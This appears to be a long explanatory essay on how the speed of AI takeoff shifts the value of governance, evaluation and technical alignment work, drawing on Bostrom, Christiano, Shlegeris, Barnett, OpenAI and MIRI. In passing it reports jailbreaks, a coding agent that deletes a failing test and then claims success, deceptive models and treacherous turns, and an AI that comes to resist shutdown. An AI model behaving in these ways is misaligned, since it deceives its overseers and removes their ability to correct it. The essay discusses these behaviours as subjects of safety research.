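# How the speed of AI progress changes the relative value of governance and technical alignment work

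## Takeoff speed, and the two kinds of safety work it is said to favour

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable than people. Researchers disagree about how long it will take. Some expect years, with each generation of systems in wide use before a stronger one appears, while others expect months or less. People who want advanced AI to go well can work on the systems themselves, making them do what their developers and users intend, or on the tests, laws and institutions around them. Many choose between the two based partly on how fast they expect takeoff to be.

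Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a long argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, and Paul Christiano, who thought a gradual one more likely but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. Alexander gives the usual rule that the slower you expect takeoff to be, the weaker the case for perfecting the technical side in advance and the stronger the case for learning to steer governments and companies. In a gradual takeoff, people can test systems a little below human ability, see how they behave and win officials over before the danger peaks. Ordinary political and commercial competition determines the outcome, rather than any single actor, so policy can have a large effect. In a sudden takeoff, researchers have to develop alignment theory beforehand, without trial and error. Whoever builds the first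 very powerful system could also apply that theory directly, without lobbying anyone.

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives a more everyday example. Users regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and developers block them in the next version. This would continue in a gradual takeoff, but in a fast one developers might have to block every jailbreak before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely while they were still working on a fix.

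### How slow is slow?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured takeoff by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost every intellectual task. A slow takeoff on his scale lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Behind the scale is a simple model, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, sets out. Intelligence $I$ grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, which Bostrom calls optimization power ($O$), divided by the difficulty of improving it further, which he calls recalcitrance ($R$):

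$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

If the effort put into improving an AI and the difficulty of improving it both stay constant, its intelligence grows linearly. Past the point Bostrom calls the crossover, most of that effort comes from the AI itself, so effort rises with intelligence. Growth is then exponential if difficulty stays constant and faster still if difficulty falls, but it stalls if difficulty rises quickly enough. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one.

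The reading guide's writer was unpersuaded, mainly because the crossover might be a long way off. For example, if Google made its search engine 10% faster and its own staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement would save them 0.05% of their time. The next improvement would then arrive about 1.0005 times as quickly, which is a real feedback loop but too weak to cause explosive growth.

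Christiano proposed a different measure in 2018, based on world output. Takeoff is slow if output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. (He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on.) Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year, while a four-year doubling means about 19% a year and a one-year doubling means 100%. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked whether a takeoff faster than Christiano's slow one would be new in history. It checked estimates of past world output to see whether each doubling in *n* years had followed a completed doubling in 4*n* years or less, and found two apparent exceptions, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC.

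Bostrom's definition is about what AI can do, while Christiano's is about what the economy produces. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the two can diverge if capability rises sharply inside laboratories before anyone outside uses the results. Yudkowsky made a related objection to Christiano, arguing that regulators can keep useful but imperfect AI off the market for years, so output might barely move until very late. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also warns against using output as a proxy for takeoff speed.

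The economic test can be awkward even without regulators. In an example from *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, AI substitutes perfectly for human labour and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. If human output stays flat, the economy grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before that doubling. These rates compound to roughly 98%, just short of the doubling that Christiano's test requires. Steady AI progress therefore falls almost exactly on the border between slow and fast takeoff, and the first of those four years would look ordinary to an economist.

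Most of the argument about safety work concerns takeoff speeds that Bostrom called "moderate". In this argument, a *gradual* takeoff (also called slow or soft) lasts years, with slightly weaker systems in wide use before each stronger one. A *fast* takeoff (also called hard takeoff or "FOOM") takes months or less. Much of what is now called slow takeoff would still be extremely quick by a legislature's standards.

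### Speed, and four things people confuse with it

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) separates several ideas that earlier writing on takeoff tended to treat as one. Carlsmith notes that a takeoff can be fast while still following past trends, without any actor getting far ahead of the rest, and without AI improving AI. He also thinks serious danger can arise without any of the dramatic variants of takeoff, so a gradual takeoff is not necessarily safe.

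**Discontinuity** is a jump well above the past trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same gain. By that measure, chess programs made a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* defines continuous takeoff as development roughly in line with extrapolations from past progress. A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. A minor journal reports better scores on some benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. At that rate, the climb from 100, the human average, to 200 takes less than eight months. That is moderate on Bostrom's scale but fast in the looser sense of "months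 or less", even though the growth rate never changed.

The distinction matters when choosing safety work. Without a jump, a safety method that works on this year's system has a fair chance of working on next year's, even if next year's is far stronger. After a jump, the method may no longer work, no matter how much time has passed.

An **intelligence explosion** is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and compresses years of progress into months or less. AI Impacts observes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would come only a little faster than the one before. A fast takeoff could also happen without an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith gives the example of Bostrom's "hardware overhang", where enough computing hardware already exists to run very capable AI and only the software is missing, so AI capabilities surge once someone writes it. The feedback loop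 could also exist without causing an explosion. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which a decade or more separates AI that can carry out all research and development from superintelligence, because better algorithms get harder to find or because hardware and data run short.

*Recursive self-improvement* is closely related to the intelligence explosion. Carlsmith uses the phrase narrowly, for a particular system that improves itself and then uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. Others use it for AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors, even if no single system rewrites itself.

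**Concentration** is about who has the powerful systems. A fast takeoff makes it more likely that one company or country will end up far ahead, because rivals have little time to catch up. But if several companies use similar methods and amounts of computing power, they might all accelerate together. Concentration can matter as much as speed for governance, because it determines how many parties have to agree before a rule has any effect.

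Finally, **time to onset** is how long it takes for takeoff to begin, as distinct from how fast it then goes. Carlsmith does not include it in his list of takeoff variants, but people often confuse it with speed, usually by hearing "soon" as "sudden". Sarma and colleagues note that even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which very powerful AI arrives within a few years, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. Takeoff could also start late and go fast, which would give people time before it rather than during it. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that a later start would let today's level of AI spread through the economy first. Governments might use it to make better decisions. More people might also use it to learn to make biological weapons, though the essay concludes that the benefits are larger on balance.

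So anyone who favours governance "because there is time" has to say whether they mean time before takeoff or during it. A law that takes three years to pass can be in force for a six-month takeoff that starts four years from now, but it can't reflect anything people learn during those six months.

### The kinds of work

*Technical alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. One example is adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Researchers hope the judge can spot the better argument even when the judge could not have answered the question alone.

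*Governance* covers the laws, standards, company policies and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. One example is a responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits in advance to particular safeguards once its models reach particular levels of ability. Sarma and colleagues suggest another, in which AI laboratories would tell regulators or an independent body how much of their research AI now does. At present only the laboratories can see that figure, and it is probably the best early sign of an intelligence explosion.

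*Deployment-stage evaluation* means testing a finished model for dangerous abilities or conduct shortly before release, and monitoring it in use. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks.

Evaluation involves both technical work and governance, which the debate usually treats as two separate sides. Designing a test that a model cannot pass by accident, or by recognising that it is a test, is technical work that uses many of the same skills as alignment research. Requiring companies to run the test, and deciding what happens when a model fails, is governance. The requirement is needed because testing would otherwise depend on each company's goodwill, but it only produces paperwork if the test is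 poor. This is one reason people who appear to disagree about "technical work or governance" sometimes want the same projects. Evaluation is also worth counting separately because takeoff speed affects it differently. A test takes weeks or months to design and run, and it is useful only if the model is still the one people need to worry about when the results come in.

### Where the next person helps most

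The comparison between technical work and governance here is about *marginal value*, the good done by one more unit of effort given the effort that others will make anyway. It doesn't require deciding which kind of work matters more in total. In an invented example, a thousand alignment researchers together prevent fifty serious failures a year, and twenty evaluators prevent ten. The researchers do more good as a group. But if one more researcher would prevent a hundredth of a failure a year, because the best projects already have people on them, and one more evaluator would prevent a third of one, then a donor who can fund only one salary should hire the evaluator.

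Takeoff speed matters here mostly because it changes how much safety work other people will do. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expect a gradual takeoff to spread concern about AI through society, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change or beyond. That could lead to hundreds of times more safety work than had been done before. A fast takeoff would not bring this extra work. They conclude that technical safety research today should generally aim at fast-takeoff scenarios, even though a gradual takeoff would be preferable.

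A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose safety work has diminishing returns, so that after *N* units the next one is worth 1/*N*, and suppose a gradual takeoff brings a hundred times as much work as a fast one. A unit of work done today is then worth a hundred times more if takeoff is fast. Even someone who gives a fast takeoff only a one-in-ten chance should aim their work at it, because the expected value of doing so (0.1 × 1) is about eleven times that of aiming at a gradual one (0.9 × 0.01).

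I̶t would be a mistake to lean on the factor of eleven.

The calculation assumes that every unit of work does some good. If safety instead requires some minimum amount of work, and a fast takeoff leaves the world far below it, then one more unit in that scenario achieves nothing and the advantage disappears. The calculation also treats the speed of takeoff as fixed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a researcher choosing a technical project may reasonably assume a fast takeoff, but someone choosing an overall strategy may not, because the strategy can itself change the speed. Where people have any influence over the speed, they should generally push for a slower takeoff.

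Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, applies the same reasoning to the choice of technical projects. If takeoff is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so the people already worried about it will do most of the alignment research that ever happens. They should therefore try to solve a technical problem themselves. If takeoff is gradual, many alignment problems will appear first in commercial products, and companies will assign large teams to them. Worried researchers then have to predict what those teams will neglect. Shlegeris came to think, for instance, that companies would use simple versions of debate and adversarial training without prompting.

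This reasoning weakens the usual rule more than its supporters tend to notice. Even if a gradual takeoff suits governance, it doesn't follow that the next person should go into governance. A gradual takeoff gives governance more scope, but if Cotton-Barratt and Ord are right about public concern, it will also bring in many officials, campaigners and lobbyists. Whether another person should join them depends on what they will overlook, and on whether someone who starts early can shape rules that latecomers would find hard to change.

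There are four positions on whether the speed of AI progress should determine which safety work to prioritise. The first is that gradual progress favours evaluation and governance, because weaker systems will fail visibly while there is still time to test for the problem and write rules against it. The second is that technical research comes first at any speed, because no test or law can make a system safe if nobody knows how to build a safe one. The third is that fast progress is the best reason to work on governance that slows the growth of capability until safety work can keep up. The fourth is that the speed of AI's effects depends more on how quickly people and organisations adopt it than on what it can do, so the most useful work is helping institutions adapt.

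## The case that gradual progress favours evaluation and governance

The case for evaluation and governance in a gradual takeoff is that people can learn from weaker systems in time to make stronger ones safe. Suppose an AI agent for writing software sometimes deletes a test it can't pass and then reports success. This agent can ruin a product but probably can't do anything worse. Users complain, outside testers find the same behaviour in rival products, and a regulator requires companies to check for it before release. By the time a far stronger agent is running a power grid, there is already a test for this behaviour and a rule requiring companies to use it.

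This story has four steps, and each depends on assumptions:

1. Companies release weaker systems before stronger ones. There must be no large jump between generations, and companies must not keep their strongest models to themselves.
2. The weaker systems fail, and people notice. A system capable of the failure must not also be capable of hiding it.
3. Testers and regulators learn something that still applies to the next system. Stronger systems must fail for much the same reasons as weaker ones.
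4. A fix or a rule is in force before the next dangerous system arrives. Somebody must know how to fix the problem, and companies must have a reason to adopt the fix.

Takeoff speed matters most for the last step. Suppose a fault is a nuisance in the systems that first show it but would be a disaster in systems eight times as capable, on some agreed scale. People have three years to respond if capability doubles every year, but six months if it doubles every two months. A company might retrain its model within either period, but a law that takes two years to pass would pass in time only in the slower case.

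Because every step has to succeed, an extra person does the most good at the weakest one. Suppose people notice 90% of serious faults, understand 90% of those they notice, and get a fix in force in time for 30% of those they understand. They would then prevent about 24 of every 100 disasters. Raising the 30% to 40% would prevent another eight, while noticing every fault would prevent fewer than three more. In this example an extra person would do more good in governance, but if rules came quickly and testing was poor, they would do more good in evaluation.

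### Dealing with misbehaviour as it appears

Matthew Barnett argued in 2019 that people might be able to manage even a deceptive AI in this way. Researchers had long worried about a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while its developers can still modify it and turns on them once they can't. One response is to be extremely cautious and make sure that no system ever lies about its intentions. Another is to monitor systems in use and shut down any that turn out to be pursuing something their developers didn't intend.

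Barnett thought extreme caution was the better choice if a newly deployed AI could suddenly leap ahead of the rest of civilisation, since its developers would have to get its values right the first time. If each system was only slightly better than the last, monitoring AIs and shutting them down looked more promising to him. No single system would have more power than all the earlier ones combined, and people could use those earlier ones to monitor it. He expected failures to look more like a bad product launch, such as Microsoft's release of Windows Vista, than a takeover.

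He concluded that anyone who expects continuous progress should concentrate on problems that people can't solve as they come up. These may include some technical problems and exclude some policy problems, so his conclusion isn't quite a recommendation to work on governance.

Critics replied that an AI too weak to win would have no reason to rebel. It could follow instructions, subtly influence how people build its successors, and wait. Barnett answered that some deceptions would fail before the first one succeeded, and developers would learn from the failures. In his view, an AI that could hide its intentions indefinitely would already have succeeded. Developers can learn this way only if weak systems try to deceive people before they are good at it, and if people notice.

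Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, described in 2022 how evaluators might catch a model's attempt at deception. During training, developers repeatedly test the model on a set of deception tasks, which Kulveit calls tripwires. If abilities grow continuously, the developers will at some point have a model that tries to deceive them and does it badly, because it won't go from hopeless at deception to fooling everyone in one training step. They can use this model to find out which alignment methods work, and show it to people who doubted that AI would ever deceive anyone. They can also slow or stop training if the scores start to climb steeply.

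Companies may deploy misaligned systems even when everyone can see the danger. Systems that can't yet take over would still do most of what people ask, so companies could earn a lot by deploying them. Each company would keep its revenue while everyone shared the risk, and the combined power of these systems could pass a point of no return without any single release looking reckless. Shutting down bad systems one at a time wouldn't help much, because the danger comes from all of them together. No company can fix that alone, which is probably the best argument for adding governance to Barnett's account.

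### Work that companies will do anyway

If Shlegeris is right that a gradual takeoff leads companies to do much of the alignment work themselves, outsiders have to look for work those companies will neglect. Shlegeris describes this effort as an odd collaboration across time with a much larger group of engineers, who will later be responsible for powerful systems and may not be cautious enough.

Those engineers are likely to use iterated amplification without being told to. This method uses current AI systems to help people train and judge stronger ones. Shlegeris at first thought of it as a proposal that companies might never have considered, but he came to see it as a forecast of what they would do anyway. He thought its inventors' main contribution was working out how far the idea could go.

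Companies will probably neglect faults their customers can't see. One critic of Shlegeris argued that developers fix problems until the problems stop being visible, and that training an AI to please human raters can teach it to conceal faults. In the critic's example, Facebook users disliked a news feed that maximised clicks, and the company moved away from it. Echo chambers were harder to spot, because each user's feed looked fine to them. A harm that nobody connected with the feed would put no pressure on the company. Shlegeris replied that people who use AI a lot will notice when it is slightly misaligned, and that small catastrophes would make the larger danger more obvious.

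If the critic is right, the neglected work includes both research on detecting hidden faults and rules that make companies look for faults their customers will never complain about. So Shlegeris's argument lowers the value of some technical work, mainly the simple versions of methods that companies need in order to sell a product, but it doesn't favour governance as such.

How much governance gains by comparison depends on how much governance work a gradual takeoff attracts. Suppose, as before, that after *N* units of work the next one is worth 1/*N*. If a gradual takeoff brings a hundred times as much technical work and twenty times as much governance work, the next unit of governance becomes five times as valuable relative to the next unit of technical work, although both are worth less than they were. If governance work grows two-hundredfold instead, its relative value halves. (The sum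 leaves out the greater scope that governance has when there is time to use it, which counts in its favour.)

Barnett argues in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) that substantial regulation will probably come by default, so people worried about AI should work on making it thoughtful and well targeted. He goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he writes that societies usually overregulate new technologies and that pushing for more AI regulation is likely to overshoot. On that view, an additional person campaigning for regulation could do harm.

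Others answered that the AI policies of that period had taken a huge amount of effort by people in the AI safety community. If so, part of what Barnett counts as the default response was done by the people he is advising to do something else.

### Releasing systems in order to learn from them

OpenAI has made gradual progress central to its safety strategy. Under what it calls *iterative deployment*, it releases a series of increasingly capable models so that everyone can learn from each before the next. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company wrote that it wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than people. It argued that a gradual transition would give policymakers time to see what was happening and regulate while the stakes were fairly low. It added that most expert predictions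 about AI had been wrong so far, which made it hard to plan without experience.

A later statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, ties the strategy to continuous progress. If AGI were going to arrive in one sudden moment, developers could only practise for it, by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI says it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 for this reason. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company concedes that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

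Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the staged release of GPT-2 was already in the spirit of iterative deployment. A company that releases a model in stages can learn from each stage without releasing anything quickly.

The case for moving quickly is more elaborate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the safest takeoff might be one that starts soon and goes slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) reconstructs the reasoning, though neither of the two outsiders who wrote it was fully convinced. On this reasoning, waiting could make takeoff faster, even though it gives people extra time beforehand. If computing hardware piles up while AI development pauses, the first developer to resume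 can use it all at once and leap ahead. More companies and countries may also start developing AI in the meantime, making it harder for everyone to agree to slow down.

They also argue that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and regulators, who usually respond to things that already exist, can respond to those systems. Withholding a model can therefore be dangerous. If a rival releases something similar a year later, the public faces one big jump in capability instead of two small ones.

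One reader of the post guessed that a pause would gain six months now and lose three months later, which makes it worthwhile unless the later months are more than twice as valuable. Another thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research. Together these guesses imply that a pause gives up the equivalent of thirty present-day months to gain six, though this result depends almost entirely on the tenfold guess. A third reader objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology.

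OpenAI's recent plans raise some doubts about the argument. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls iterative deployment one of the most important things the company has worked out, but says it isn't the only safety strategy. He expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious problems before going further. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and name building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals. They think alignment research will need help from such AI, and they want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

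Automated research is also one of the most likely ways for a gradual takeoff to speed up. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that ordinary policy tools should work if AI develops like earlier technologies, but that typical regulation may not do much if superintelligence arrives at an unprecedented speed. So a developer that relies on learning between releases also needs a way to keep releases far enough apart. Competition makes that hard for one company to do alone.

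### What a gradual takeoff costs

A gradual takeoff gives rivals time to join. Once moderately capable AI earns money, more companies and states have a reason to build it, and each has a reason to save on safety. If safety added 10% to a developer's costs, a few worried researchers might persuade the head of a small laboratory to pay that, but persuading a trillion-dollar company would take a lot of public pressure. For this reason, the outsiders who reconstructed OpenAI's strategy would start the takeoff soon, while the leading developers were still few, Western and unusually aware of the risks, as they were in 2023.

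Gradual progress may itself create some of the pressure to make AI safe. Small accidents frighten customers and regulators, and a company that expects this has a commercial reason to be careful. Developers might all accept 1% more training time for safety, but they would be much less likely to accept a hundred times the computing power and three extra years of testing. Technical research that reduces the time and computing power safety requires therefore makes governance easier, and a rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of skipping safety work.

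Wide use also spreads dangerous abilities. A model that helps biologists might also help someone design a pathogen, and once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't take them back. In 2023 OpenAI said it could change its approach to deployment because of harms such as empowering malicious actors and accelerating an unsafe race.

Altman now puts more emphasis on defence across society, including countermeasures that work against any pathogen and AI that helps secure critical infrastructure. Altman and Pachocki add that spreading power widely is itself safer, because more people can then help build the defences. This seems more convincing for software than for biology, because a software company can send out a patch within days but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly.

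Growing dependence is harder to notice. Few people check a calculator's arithmetic by hand, so most would never notice an occasional, subtly wrong answer. The longer AI goes without causing a catastrophe, the easier it becomes to dismiss warnings as alarmist. A society that depends on AI will also be reluctant to switch it off.

Sudden dangers with an obvious threshold have sometimes received more care than gradual ones. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and physicists did a similar safety review for CERN's collider. A gradual takeoff may never reach an obvious point for such a review. If developers take twenty steps, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the total risk is about 18%, though no single step looks alarming.

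Supporters of governance can reply that responsible scaling policies, and laws built on the same idea, set a clear threshold for a danger that develops slowly and would otherwise have none. But it is hard to write commitments that last, because AI could cause mass unemployment or political unrest before it reaches its most dangerous stage, and an institution designed today might not suit the world that follows. That favours building knowledge and training adaptable people over founding particular organisations.

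### When every system does as it is told

In making the case for continuity in 2022, Kulveit warned that people could end up powerless and with no idea what was going on even if developers aligned each human-level system almost perfectly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this warning into a full account of how people might lose influence without any AI trying to seize it.

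Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters at least as much that none of these systems can run without human labour. About 60% of US output goes to workers, so most people have money to spend and companies have a reason to make what people want. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, who tend to have less say.

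AI could replace workers, officials and soldiers everywhere without anyone planning it. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that don't, and countries that insist on them fall behind their rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point against OpenAI in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that solving alignment "in every useful sense" would still leave strong competitive pressure to give AI more autonomy and authority.

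Solving a problem in one area can create a weakness in another. For example, if governments tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, they solve the immediate economic problem. But people then depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer needs their taxes.

In this scenario, every AI already does what people want and the trouble comes from the incentives of the people and institutions using it, so the link to governance is fairly direct. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output and the number of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and making democratic processes faster and more representative.

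They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the value it gives up, and a country that adopts a rule alone loses ground to others. They also want technical work, such as AI delegates that can faithfully represent a person's interests, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their argument therefore supports research into governance more strongly than it supports any particular law.

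*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, disputes the economic argument for gradual disempowerment. It argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. A few people are more likely to end up with most of the power, and it is hard to see why they would let themselves lose it if they had honest superintelligent advisers. The paper's guess is that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

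Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Gradual disempowerment could still happen if an AI does what its developer wants, but it is very unlikely if the AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Even if the critic is right about the economics, preventing a handful of people from holding nearly all the power is largely a job for governance.

People might also refuse to accept a gradual loss of influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that restrains it. They describe a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although history gives good reason to expect organised resistance and serious conflict. Fear of advanced AI might cause upheaval before the technology does, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can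 ruin a sound bank. Resistance could protect people's influence without much help from specialists, but it could also leave governments writing rules in the middle of a crisis.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes the practical objection that a gradual danger can wait, because people will understand it better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them deal with it. This is Barnett's 2019 reasoning, used here as a reason to put off governance work. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, however, that the process may weaken the means of correcting it, because workers whom nobody needs can't usefully strike and protesters can't do much against a state with automated police. People usually get better at responding to an ordinary fault as they learn more about it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people here would lose the power to respond while they were still learning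 what was wrong, so work on institutions would do more good before the process was far along.

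## The case that technical research comes first at any speed

Governments can require lifts to have safety brakes because somebody has invented them. Nobody has yet found a method that reliably makes a very powerful AI do what its developers intend, so companies couldn't comply with a law that required superintelligence to be safe. This is the simplest reason to put technical research first, and it applies at any takeoff speed. A second reason is that in a fast takeoff, people would have no time to look for the method once they needed it.

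### The argument from a fast takeoff

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed everything people knew about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. If AI went from human level to far beyond it anywhere near as quickly, no legislature could respond, and the laws and safety methods would be the same at the end as at the start.

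In a 2025 discussion of MIRI's views, one defender conceded that Go programs took about eight years to get from playing at all to beating everyone, and that chess programs took about forty. But only the last stretch has to be fast for the argument to hold. According to *The Problem*, a 2025 MIRI essay by Bensinger and colleagues, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is an unusually easy case, though, because a program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything in the outside world.

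Developers with no time to invent new safety methods would use whatever methods they already had. They couldn't safely wait for better ones, because a leader who stopped to do more research might lose the lead to a developer who kept going. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to do the same.

Researchers would also have only one chance to get alignment right. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the cause, but a powerful enough AI could kill everyone who might have learned from the failure. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try" and thinks most of the danger comes from it. He does think alignment is possible. He thinks researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future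 containing the simple ideas that turned out to work.

Finally, methods that worked on weaker systems might all stop working at once. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He and his MIRI colleague Yudkowsky base the idea on human evolution. Natural selection favoured whoever left the most descendants, and it produced drives such as hunger and sexual desire. Those drives led to children until people became clever enough to invent contraception. People then kept the drives but often avoided having children.

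Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games. It learns to follow instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly, so the company decides alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes good enough at general reasoning to master physics and biotechnology. Its skills carry over to these new subjects because accurate thinking is useful everywhere and many kinds of training teach it. Nothing similar keeps its goals in place, since an AI can think accurately in pursuit of almost any goal. It can now also work out that being shut down would interfere with nearly any goal it might have, so its training to accept shutdown stops working.

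Others read the evolutionary evidence differently. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews the dispute, including Quintin Pope's argument that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn and Beren Millidge's that alignment probably generalizes further than capability does. Optimists think an AI robustly motivated to be obedient will apply that motivation in all sorts of unfamiliar situations. Pessimists doubt that developers will have given it that motivation. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI, and mostly favors the pessimistic view.

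If all of this is right, people have to prepare in advance. They can do that with laws as well as with safety methods, so the argument doesn't quite show that technical research should come before governance.

It also counts against a lot of technical research. If a sharp gain in capability breaks the methods that worked on weaker systems, another year of testing methods on today's models may achieve very little. The useful work would be on theory that holds up through the jump, and in 2022 Soares thought almost nobody was doing it. An extra researcher would help by joining that small group, provided the problem is soluble in time. (MIRI itself now concentrates on policy.)

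In a fast takeoff, only one company may have to adopt a safety method, but Yudkowsky thinks that company would then have to use its AI to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. He says the AI would need to be roughly powerful enough to destroy the world's AI chips, though he doesn't recommend doing that. A company that used its AI to stop its rivals would in effect be governing them, without a law or anyone's consent. Soares writes that enough technical mastery might in principle substitute for political solutions, but he expects people to need both.

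### What a longer takeoff doesn't change

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their case depends on speed. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they aren't sure whether AI will plateau on the way to superintelligence. Their best guess is that capability has thresholds, but they call this "ultimately just a guess". In the book's fictional scenario, AIs not far beyond human ability cause the disaster.

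A reader of Shlegeris's post gave several less drastic reasons for starting early. Shlegeris had advised looking for work that companies will neglect, but the reader thought simply trying to solve the technical problem would be extremely valuable even if everyone knew takeoff would be gradual.

One reason is that nobody knows how long the research will take. If takeoff lasts *N* years and the research takes *N* + 1, the method arrives a year late, however large *N* is. Suppose the research is equally likely to take any length of time up to twenty years. Starting a year earlier then raises the chance of finishing in time by five percentage points, whether takeoff lasts two years or fifteen. A longer takeoff makes success more likely, but it doesn't make the extra year less useful. (This depends on being very unsure. Someone confident that the research will take three years would gain a lot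 from a head start on a two-year takeoff and nothing from a head start on a ten-year one.)

Extra people can't always make up for lost time, either. If a research programme consists of five experiments that each take a year, and each depends on the result of the one before, it will take five years even with a hundred times as many researchers. Finishing the first experiment before takeoff would save a year, which hiring more researchers later could not do.

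The earlier calculation, in which a hundredfold increase in safety work makes today's work worth a hundredth as much, does not account for the order in which people have to do the work. It is still a reasonable guide for tasks that many people can do at the same time, such as searching a finished model for jailbreaks, but it undervalues early work on problems that take a long series of steps.

Early results can also change what people build. If researchers knew which branch of machine learning led to safer AI, they could develop that branch faster than the others, but they would need to know long before companies had committed to one. In an extreme case, someone might prove that nobody can make AGI safe with anything like current methods. The only option would then be a worldwide ban on building it that way, and it would be far better to find the proof now than in five years. But the proof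 would help only if governments enforced the ban.

The last reason is that good ideas can take decades to spread, as evolution and plate tectonics did, and every organisation with a supercomputer would have to understand and apply the principles of AI safety. Someone replied that concern about bias in machine learning had become close to a consensus in about five years. The original reader objected that people had agreed bias was bad without agreeing on what to do about it. They wanted AI safety to become like bridge safety, with established practices that everyone follows and the law requires.

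Regulation can spread an alignment method faster than persuasion alone. Plate tectonics spread slowly because geologists had to persuade one another, but engineers must follow a building code even if they have never read the research behind it. If ideas spread slowly, that is a reason both to find the method early and to have a regulator ready to require it.

### Whether today's fixes will still work

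All this assumes that what researchers learn from today's systems will help with future ones. Another critic of Shlegeris imagined engineers training a self-driving car in simulation. Each time it misbehaves, they add a patch, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, and after 1,001 patches it drives acceptably. Almost none of this work would help align a different kind of AI. In a gradual takeoff, companies could do an enormous amount of such safety work and still be no closer to making a superintelligence safe.

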